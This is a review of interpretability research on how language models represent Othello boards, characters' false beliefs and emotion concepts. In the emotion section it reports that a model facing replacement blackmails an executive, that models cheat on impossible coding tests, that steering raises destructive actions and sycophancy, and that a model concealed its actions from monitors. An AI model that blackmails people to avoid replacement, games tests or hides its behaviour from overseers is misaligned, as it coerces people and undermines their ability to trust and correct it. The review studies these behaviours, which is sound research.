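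The network also computes the board differently from a person. A person would update the board after each move, but eight layers cannot carry out 60 updates in sequence. Researchers who reverse-engineered the network in 2024 found many local rules instead. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. It also responds wrongly when B4 or C4 is already "mine", and later layers correct the error. The researchers thought "bag of heuristics" described the network best, but they could not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside the heuristics.

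Transformers can learn more than local rules, at least in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and depends on these representations in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input, so it does not have to reconstruct it.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks behave as though they have a coherent model of the board. They argue that making legal moves is weak evidence of such a model. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, a program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. Their compression test takes two move lists that lead to the same board and checks whether the network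 accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test checks whether the network distinguishes different boards by the continuations each allows.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the synthetic network scored 0.98 on compression and 0.99 and 1.00 on the two measures of distinction. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the predicted moves with random legal ones, the synthetic network completed 97 per cent of games legally, while the championship network completed 5 per cent.

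Nanda and colleagues found the linear board in the network that passed, although later papers sometimes cite this study as evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragile. The championship network was trained on less than a hundredth as many games, played by people who were trying to win, so it is unclear whether the amount or the kind of data explains its different result. The scores also depend on how probable a move must be to count as accepted. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) objects to such thresholds and instead searches for move sequences that make a network fail.

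Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and examined how the networks labelled the rest. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should not consistently give the same label to different positions. Their Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game did not improve either score.

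The choice between "black" and "mine" cannot explain this result, because the test depends only on whether two boards are identical. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it got squares wrong, but the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one.

This is good evidence against the claim that learning Othello gives a network a general-purpose representation of the board that it will use for any new task. It does not contradict the editing results, because a network can use a board representation to predict moves and still rely on other activations when it is fine-tuned on another task. The networks may also have learned the game less well than the original one. The paper says in one place that about 90 per cent of their top predictions were legal moves and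 in another that nearly 100 per cent were, while the original network trained on synthetic games reached 99.99 per cent.

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits and found that it had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. In the most detailed reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure partly to the way the training data divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, which left the network with a poor map of space. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. With a long history of positions, their transformer fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. The original network's failure was therefore not a general limit of transformers. Nobody has yet shown that a similar change would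 make an Othello network pass the 2025 test.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation for the Othello result. It separates the training signal into parts and finds that the part rewarding prediction of the next move makes the network tend to group boards by their legal moves. Computing information in advance for predicting later moves and using the same weights at every position in the game both help the network preserve the rest of the board.

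## False beliefs and theory of mind

Othello-GPT had one board to represent, but a reader of a story sometimes has to track both what is true and what a character believes, because the character's beliefs may be outdated. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind", and they have tested it with false-belief stories since the 1980s.

In the best-known false-belief story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she expect to find it? The right answer is the basket. Someone who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location instead of Sally's belief about it.

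A person could also get this right through a general ability to keep old information apart from new, without a special understanding of minds. Photographs provide a control because they can be outdated but have no beliefs. If someone photographs the marble in the basket before Anne moves it, the picture still shows it there. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, review brain-imaging research on this comparison. One region, the right temporoparietal junction (rTPJ), responds substantially more to false beliefs than to photographs, maps or signs with the same outdated content. Researchers usually take this to mean that people have specialised machinery for reasoning about minds. Not everyone agrees, and a 2011 paper discusses whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory.

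Language models can pass false-belief tests too, but small changes to the stories can make them fail. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which accuracy on deliberately difficult stories fell to 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, both now old models. Adults sometimes fail altered versions as well, so the failures alone do not distinguish models from people. False-belief stories are common in training data, so a model could pass by recalling the usual plot. It could also use something like the specialised system that neuroscientists propose for people, or a general ability to keep track of changes.

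### Probing for other people's beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories from the BigToM test set. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. Zhu and colleagues followed each version of this story with a statement about the pitcher and labelled the statement from two points of view, Noor's and an all-knowing observer's.

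| Story | Statement | For Noor | For the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | false | false |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains almond milk | false | true |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains oat milk | true | false |

They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head at the last token. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's label accurately. For Noor's label, most probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

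The table suggests that Noor's label is harder because it depends on both the statement and whether she saw the swap, while the observer's label depends only on the statement. A linear probe cannot compute that combination from two separate pieces of information, for the same reason that it could not find "black" discs from "mine" and the turn in Othello-GPT, so the network must have done at least some of the combining itself. However, the combination need not involve beliefs. A photograph of the pitcher taken before or after the swap would have the same four labels, and Zhu and colleagues did not test this case.

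They then steered the model. The most effective direction stood for "true for Noor but false for the observer". It raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 per cent and lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 per cent. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31 to 58 per cent. Random directions and a direction for "true for Noor" alone had almost no effect.

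Steering had a different effect on DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent and its true-belief accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent, but the share of cases in which it got both versions right barely changed, from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering seems mostly to have changed which answer DeepSeek tended to give, without making it better at distinguishing the two situations.

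The word "self" in the paper's title also overstates what the experiment tested. Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's label as the model's own belief, but the label records only whether a statement is true in the story. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) examines the separate question of whether models have belief-like states of their own, using criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein (2025).

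*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes could easily read the observer's label in every model, with 95 per cent accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Accuracy on the main character's label was about 80 per cent for Llama-2-13B and 60 per cent for Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised accuracy on the main character's label by as much as 29 percentage points.

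Probe accuracy for the main character's belief also changed with the prompt, even when the change should not have mattered. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy, as did adding an unrelated statement from another story. Bortoletto and colleagues expected accuracy to improve when they added a note that the statement referred to the end of the story, but it did not. Only spelling out the character's initial belief raised it. Accuracy for the observer's belief stayed at around 95 per cent or higher throughout. Part of this difference may come from the labels themselves, since an error about either the milk or what Noor saw is enough to make the reading of her belief wrong.

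As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. They concluded that the representations are structured and not by-products of spurious correlations. The control makes it unlikely that the original probes had memorised their training examples, but it cannot show that they detect beliefs. The shuffled-label probes would also perform at chance if the original probes were detecting a general signal for outdated information.

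Their steering results varied in quality. Llama-2-13B-chat improved from 31 to 87 per cent on both versions of the hardest task, inferring a belief from an action. But before steering, four models without fine-tuning scored exactly 44 per cent on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three tasks. They most likely chose an answer by its position in the list. After steering, their scores on both versions together rose to between 54 and 56 per cent, which may reflect little more than a switch to the other position.

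### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went beyond probes by using causal abstraction to test a complete algorithm. They wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container, then asked the model what one character believes a container holds. The prompt included rules for answering, such as replying "unknown" if the character could not have observed the contents. Most of the results below come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

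The proposed algorithm relies on a mechanism called a lookback. The model stores an address with a piece of information, called the payload, and places a matching pointer where it will later need that information. It then uses the pointer to find the address and retrieve the payload, much as a coat's owner uses one half of a cloakroom ticket to get back the coat that carries the other half.

Attention heads can do this matching. A head computes a query vector q at the current token and a key vector k at each earlier one, and attends to each earlier token in proportion to

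exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. If the query comes from the pointer and the key from the address, their product is large, so the head attends to the right token and copies the payload from it. Lookbacks differ from induction heads in that the model copies the same reference both to where the information is stored and to where it will be needed.

In an example story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what Carla believes the cup contains and ends with "Answer:". According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer as follows.

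1. It gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, an internal marker for whether it came first or second among its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is coffee's own ID, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the final colon. These copies are the pointer.
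4. In the binding lookback, the pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings the payload "second drink" to the colon. The model has now worked out which drink it needs, but not its name.
5. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and attention brings back the word.

An algorithm this detailed makes unusual predictions. To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues paired the story with another in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the correct answer to the same question was "tea". They then copied the residual stream at the final colon from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time.

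If the colon already holds the answer, patching it should change the output to "tea". If it holds only the ID "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the story it is processing and output "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories. Patching layers 34 to 52 did change the output to "beer". Patching after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the answer lookback seems to take place between layers 52 and 56.

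This is a severe test because a model that simply carried the answer forward might output "coffee" or "tea", but nothing would lead it to output "beer". Salhan and Voudouris's objection to flexible maps in causal abstraction also largely doesn't apply to this result. Prakash and colleagues trained a method to find the smaller subspace that held each ID, but the effect also appeared when they replaced the whole vector, which requires no trained map.

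Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the pointer and address come from the same source. If they do, swapping the ordering IDs at the character and object tokens should change the pointer and address in the same way, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When the researchers froze the activations at the drink tokens, only the pointer could change, so the model should have picked the other drink. Both predictions were correct, and the model switched drinks when they intervened at layers 20 to 34.

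Some stories also included sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives such a sentence a visibility ID and uses it in a third lookback, which adds what Carla did to what Bob knows. To test this, they took activations from a version of the story in which one character could see the other's actions and patched them into a version in which the character could not. Patching the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. This is consistent with a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer would leave the two mismatched.

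The evidence suggests that the visibility lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

These experiments give good evidence for the binding and answer lookbacks, but weaker evidence about false beliefs. In the Bob and Carla stories, nobody changes a container's contents after filling it, so a character may lack information but never believes anything false. The question about Carla's cup has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Prakash and colleagues also examined BigToM, which does contain false beliefs. The pointer appeared at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the original ranges. They call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all the same experiments on the BigToM stories.

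Lookbacks suit a model that processes a story before it reaches the question, because the model can store information with an address and retrieve it only if the question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found evidence consistent with this in descriptions of boxes whose contents change. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B did not find a consistent record of all the boxes at the final token, and the model seemed to work out the contents of the relevant box only after the question. By contrast, Othello-GPT, whose next move can depend on any part of the board, represents all 64 squares.

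### Photographs and Python lists as controls

Sahin and colleagues asked whether the mechanism that produces false-belief answers is specific to beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models Prakash and colleagues had studied. They kept the structure of the false-belief test, in which something records a situation and the situation then changes, but varied what did the recording. In Python, the command `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list, while `b = a` only gives the existing list a second name, so later changes to `a` also appear in `b`.

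| Task | What changes | Question | Answer if the record is outdated | Answer if it is up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Bob drives a food truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Where would Alice go to find it? | Elm Avenue (Alice had left) | Juniper Lane (Alice saw the move) |
| Photograph | Bob makes the same move | Where does the photograph show the truck? | Elm Avenue (taken before) | Juniper Lane (taken after) |
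| Python | `a[1]` changes from R to S | What is `b[1]`? | R (`b` is a copy) | S (`b` is the same list) |

They patched the output of one attention head at a time, at the final token. To find heads that signal divergence, meaning that the record no longer matches the world, they paired prompts with the same answer. Suppose Alice misses a move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first story, and sees a move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. The answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head signals that Alice's belief is outdated, patching its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards Juniper Lane. As with "beer", that answer is wrong for both stories, so a head that only carried the answer could not produce this effect.

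The score for a head is the change in the difference between two logits, the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

score = (logit of predicted answer − logit of original answer) after patching − the same difference before patching

Each extra logit multiplies the odds of the predicted answer over the original one by about 2.7. Each experiment scores all 1,920 of Qwen's attention heads, and correlating the scores from two experiments shows whether the same heads matter in both.

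The divergence scores for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with those for Python and at 0.76 with those for photographs. Python and photographs correlated at 0.85. Shared wording cannot easily explain these correlations, because the belief stories share much more language with the photograph stories than with the Python code, yet their correlation with the code was higher. The effects were not stronger for beliefs, although the comparison with the rTPJ might suggest they would be. The largest score for any one head was 5.44 logits for beliefs and 6.68 for photographs.

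The same heads could carry different signals in different tasks, so Sahin and colleagues steered the 22 heads most specific to divergence in the belief task with directions from each task. Compared with random directions of the same size, photograph directions shifted the model towards the other answer on belief prompts by 23.2 logits, belief directions by 20.9 and Python directions by 15.6. The photograph directions did better than the belief directions even though Sahin and colleagues calculated the belief directions from the test prompts, which gave those directions an advantage. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

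Transfer was less complete in the other tasks. This table gives the effect of each direction as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Python direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photograph | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Python | 36 | 39 | 100 |

If the tasks used an identical signal, all the figures would be close to 100. They are more consistent with a partly shared signal plus components that differ from task to task.

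Other heads, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. The main divergence heads for beliefs were in layers 29 to 35, and the main answer heads were in layers 36 to 46. Sahin and colleagues also patched between stories that differed in both divergence and answer. Adding each head's divergence and answer scores predicted its score in this combined condition with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for divergence alone and 0.72 for the answer alone. The scores added only approximately, since the best fit weighted the answer scores by 0.79 instead of 1.

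In the stories, the outdated answer is always the location that comes first in the text, so the "divergence" heads could simply be tracking position. The Python task separated position from copying, and the heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) than with any measure of position (at most 0.21). In a further set of Python prompts, position correlated more strongly than copying did, so Sahin and colleagues repeated the patching with the answer's position matched exactly. The effects remained at about 90 to 100 per cent of their usual size.

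That further set also showed that "divergence" needs a careful definition. If only one item in the original list changes, a copy still matches the original on every other item. The heads' outputs depended on whether the list was a copy, even for the unchanged items. The signal therefore seems to mean something like "use the stored version", not "this answer is out of date".

Sahin and colleagues suggest that the later heads use this signal to select which version to look up, and that a lookback then finds the right word. When they steered the residual stream just before layer 42, the later heads switched their attention between the old and new locations, but the answers changed less reliably. Accuracy fell from 92.9 to 64.4 per cent on true-belief stories, but only from 96.9 to 94.2 per cent on false-belief stories. Restoring the later heads' original queries undid 58 per cent of the average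 shift in logits on true-belief stories and 21 per cent on false-belief ones, so redirected attention accounts for only part of the effect.

### How far the result goes

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen, the only model Sahin and colleagues steered. In Gemma-2-27B-it, they found the same separation between divergence and answer heads, overlapping heads for beliefs and photographs, and a similar additive pattern, with a correlation of 0.99. The stories came from three templates, each with one change and one person's belief, so the results may not extend to longer plots or to what Alice thinks Bob believes.

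The experiments do not rule out processing that is specific to beliefs, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. They patched heads only at the final token, by which point the model may already have computed whether the record is outdated. That earlier step differs between tasks, since the model has to use what Alice could see for her belief, the order of events for the photograph, and the meaning of `copy` for the list. The visibility lookback may be a step that only beliefs require, but nobody has tested whether it also operates on photographs.

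Earlier studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Bortoletto and colleagues found information that matched a character's beliefs, and showed that steering could change answers about those beliefs. Neither study included a task in which information was outdated but no one held a belief, so they could not distinguish a representation of beliefs from a more general one. Calling it a representation of beliefs was confirmation-driven overreach, but mild, because the representation does help the model answer questions about beliefs.

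Psychology supplied the idea of a special faculty for understanding minds, which made "belief" the natural label for whatever a probe found. The photograph control that corrected this overreach also came from psychology. Psychologists had faced the same ambiguity with children and had been using photographs to address it since at least 1990, more than thirty years before the first of these probing studies appeared. Researchers who borrow a hypothesis from another science can borrow its controls too. Sahin and colleagues then added a control suited to language models, a Python task that removes the people, places and plot that a photograph story keeps.

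## Emotion concepts

A desperate character acts differently from a calm one, so representing what characters feel, as well as what they believe, can help a language model predict a story. Psychology gave researchers names for feelings, as it had for beliefs, and a theory of how feelings relate to one another. The theory predicts a shape that researchers can look for in a model's activations.

### The circumplex and its critics

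The psychologist James Russell proposed this shape in 1980. He arranged emotions in a circle, called the circumplex, around two axes. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to activated. Excitement is pleasant and activated, serenity is pleasant and calm, terror is unpleasant and activated, and gloom is unpleasant and calm.

Russell thought an emotion was more than a point on this circle. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that he used valence and arousal to describe "core affect", a continuous background state that becomes a particular emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and names it.

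Psychologists dispute several parts of this picture. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that many now prefer a V to a circle, because very pleasant and very unpleasant states both tend to be arousing. Others doubt that two dimensions are enough. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2017), for example, found 27 categories in people's reports of their own emotions. Brain imaging has not resolved the dispute. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found no brain regions that responded consistently and specifically to one category of emotion. A model whose emotions form a circumplex therefore matches an influential description of human emotion that may be wrong.

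### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose emotions because Claude often expresses enthusiasm, concern or frustration as an assistant, but rarely expresses other human states, such as hunger. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey a tenant's desperation, for example, through actions, thoughts and circumstances.

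For each story, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards. The vector for an emotion e is a difference of means:

v(e) = m(e) − m

Here m(e) is the average over the 1,200 stories about e, and m is the average over all 171 emotions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that stories about calm average (5, 1), stories about desperation average (5, −3), and all stories average (5, 0). Then the vector for calm is (0, 1) and the vector for desperation is (0, −3). The 5 disappears because every story shares it. It might reflect that they are all short pieces of English fiction.

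Stories about one emotion can also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to emotion, and this subtraction doesn't remove those differences. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variance in the neutral activations and removed them from every emotion vector.

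The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

Sofroniew and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the 171 emotion vectors. The first component, which accounted for about 27 per cent of the variance, ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the second roughly separated calm from activated ones. For 45 of the words, they could compare these positions with human ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian had published in 1977. The first component correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81, and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues considered this a sanity check and expected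 even a simple model of word meaning to show similar structure.

### Steering and "functional emotions"

To test whether Claude uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between each pair, in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

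They then added one emotion vector at a time to the tokens describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started at even odds would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after a 212-point gain and about 15 per cent of the time after a 303-point loss. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

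This is good evidence that Claude's choices depend on something these directions represent, but steering may not have changed Claude's mood. Adding the "blissful" direction to the description of an activity could just make the activity seem more pleasant.

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an earlier version of the model in a scenario set at a fictional company. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often it resorted to blackmail.

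| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 |

In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, changing the steering strength along the "desperate" direction from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so valence alone cannot explain the blackmail results.

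Sofroniew and colleagues call this phenomenon "functional emotions", meaning that Claude behaves somewhat as a person influenced by an emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help produce the behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, that its mechanisms resemble the brain's, or that emotions are the only cause of blackmail or cheating.

The researchers also don't claim to have found a lasting mood. The vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors applied to Claude, the user and fictional characters. A separate probe trained to detect a speaker's lasting emotion did well on most of the test dialogues, but the passages of ordinary text that activated it most had little emotional content.

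### A replication in Gemma

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the geometric part of the study on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 from the same prompt, words and topics. The last column of the table comes from a baseline that uses no transformer layers.

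| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma, word vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Correlation with rated valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with rated arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 rated words. Hollowell's 95 per cent intervals for Gemma are 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and both of Claude's figures fall within them.

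Arousal looks like the closer match, but Hollowell did not count it as replicated. He required each axis to hold up across layers and across different numbers of emotions, which valence did. Arousal aligned stably with the second component only from layer 27 onwards, and in earlier layers the correlation sometimes changed sign. It also stopped aligning with the second component when he reran the analysis on only the 45 rated emotions. Claude's arousal axis might not meet this standard either, since Sofroniew and colleagues found it spread over the second and third components, depending on the layer.

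Hollowell's results show that this geometry does not require assistant training or Anthropic's data, at least for valence. He did not steer Gemma, so his study does not test the causal claims.

### What the words already contain

For the baseline, Hollowell took the static vector that Gemma assigns to each token before its first layer, averaged these vectors over the same stories, and ran the same analysis on the averages. A token's static vector is the same wherever the token appears, so the baseline ignores word order and context.

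Much of the geometry was already there. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The pattern of similarities across all pairs of emotions also closely resembled the later one. Claude presumably uses different words in a story about joy than in one about grief, even when it cannot name the emotion, and the vectors for those words already differ in valence.

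The valence axis is therefore largely a finding about language. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues found that evaluation (good or bad) and activity were among the main dimensions in people's judgements of what words mean. Hollowell also cites a 2016 study of static word vectors in which valence, but not arousal, appeared among the leading components. The way models represent numbers may similarly reflect corpus statistics.

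Arousal is better evidence of what the network does with a text, because its correlation rose from 0.18 in the word vectors to 0.67 at layer 31. Without the step that removes confounds, the rise was smaller, from 0.28 to 0.62. Gemma learned its word vectors in training, so comparing against them shows what the layers add but not what an untrained network would produce.

### Other models and other stories

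van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, with only nine stories per emotion. They had each model write a set of stories and analysed both models on both sets. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.83 in Gemma-4 and 0.76 in Apertus. These are the best values from any layer, which makes them look somewhat better than a result from a layer chosen in advance. In Gemma-4, on the stories by Apertus, the correlation fell to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only slightly. On those stories, a test two-thirds of the way through the model, as in Claude, would probably have missed the valence axis.

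The correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. It peaked at 0.17 and 0.21 in the two models on Apertus's stories, and at 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's. Both models had higher correlations on Gemma's stories, so the difference probably comes from the text.

Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal. They used Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, and in Llama 3.1-8B the best component had a correlation of only 0.54 with arousal, compared with 0.89 for valence. Hollowell largely reproduced this result by drawing random sets of 27 emotions from his own data. In two out of three sets, arousal moved off the second component, and its median correlation with that component fell to 0.43. The apparent conflict between the two studies therefore came mostly from the number of emotions used.

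When Sun and colleagues combined several components to fit the arousal ratings, the correlation rose to 0.87. A fit to 27 words can reflect chance patterns, so their test on 44,728 other words is more informative. In that test, the fitted valence axis correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71, and the arousal axis at no more than 0.23. They point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack.

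Choi and Weber also used Reddit comments, which they asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify. They mapped the emotions by measuring how easily a classifier could tell each pair apart using the models' activations. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, and looked more like a V than a circle. So the match is not limited to fiction written by language models. But Choi and Weber built the maps only from comments that the models had classified correctly, less than a fifth of the total, and this selection may have favoured clear-cut cases.

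*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) shows how much such comparisons depend on method. Jeong calculated the similarity of all 210 pairs of 21 emotions in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. With identical settings, the correlations between five model families were high, at 0.74 to 0.92. But when he compared vectors from passages that a model read with vectors from stories that it wrote, the correlation within the same model was only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. Varying details of the story-writing method, such as the layer, the token position and the number of prompts, reduced agreement to between 0.02 and 0.03. Jeong does not deny that the models share a geometry, but his results mean that two studies with different settings can disagree even if the models' geometries match.

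He also found that models with similar emotion geometries can behave differently. The emotion geometries of a Qwen model and a Llama model correlated at 0.81, even though the models had opposite tendencies on two measures of compliance.

### Why steering works

Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their arousal axis while it answered harmful requests. The model refused 86.5 per cent of the requests without steering, 59.5 per cent with arousal raised and 93.5 per cent with arousal lowered. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Higher arousal also made the model agree more often with a user's political opinions.

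Sun and colleagues propose that steering towards arousal reduces refusals by changing how likely the model is to output particular words, which they call lexical mediation. This is a simpler explanation than that arousal makes the model more eager to please, as it might a person. "I can't" appeared in 77.1 per cent of refusals and in no compliant answer, while compliant answers often began with "Here" or "Yes". Compared with the directions that make the model output compliance words, those for refusal words point slightly towards unpleasant and calm. Steering towards arousal therefore makes "I can't" less likely, and the rest of the answer follows from how it begins.

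To test this, Sun and colleagues fixed the logits of 21 such words at their values from the start of the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent, whereas fixing 21 random words changed nothing. Refusing clearly depends on these words, but the evidence that steering works through them is weaker. With the words fixed, a small decrease in arousal still raised refusals from 26.0 to 44.0 per cent, compared with a rise from 86.5 to 90.0 per cent without the restriction. But steering may already have altered the values before they were fixed, and refusals had little room to rise from 86.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues do not claim that word choice is the only mechanism.

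Their explanation is harder to apply to Claude's blackmail, which follows long reasoning and does not depend on one opening word. The "desperate" vector does make words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and steering towards it made the reasoning more frantic, which could lead to blackmail. But in the coding example that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, the same vector made cheating more common without visible desperation in the text, a result that emotional vocabulary cannot easily explain.

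### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, sees the composed cheating as a sign that the vector may not represent desperation. She suggests that the model instead represents situations, such as having few options left or being observed. People describe those situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly capture them.

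Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In some tests, the "desperate" vector became more active before the model cheated, which suggests that negative emotions are dangerous. In others, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones reduced them. The trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as "paranoia", although it is not an emotion. She argues that both make the model treat the situation as calling for care.

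Different emotions can have different effects, so these results do not contradict the emotional account. Peiris replies that an account is hard to refute if it allows any emotion to have any effect. Her own account has the same problem unless researchers specify the situations in advance. She also finds it odd that the "satisfied" vector became active as the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers, so this is weak evidence against the emotional account.

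Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. For these episodes, Anthropic had reported only SAE features and automatically generated descriptions of activations. If features for concealment are active while the emotion vectors' activations do not change, a monitor based on emotions would miss this behaviour. That result would not show what the "desperate" vector represents when the model blackmails someone.

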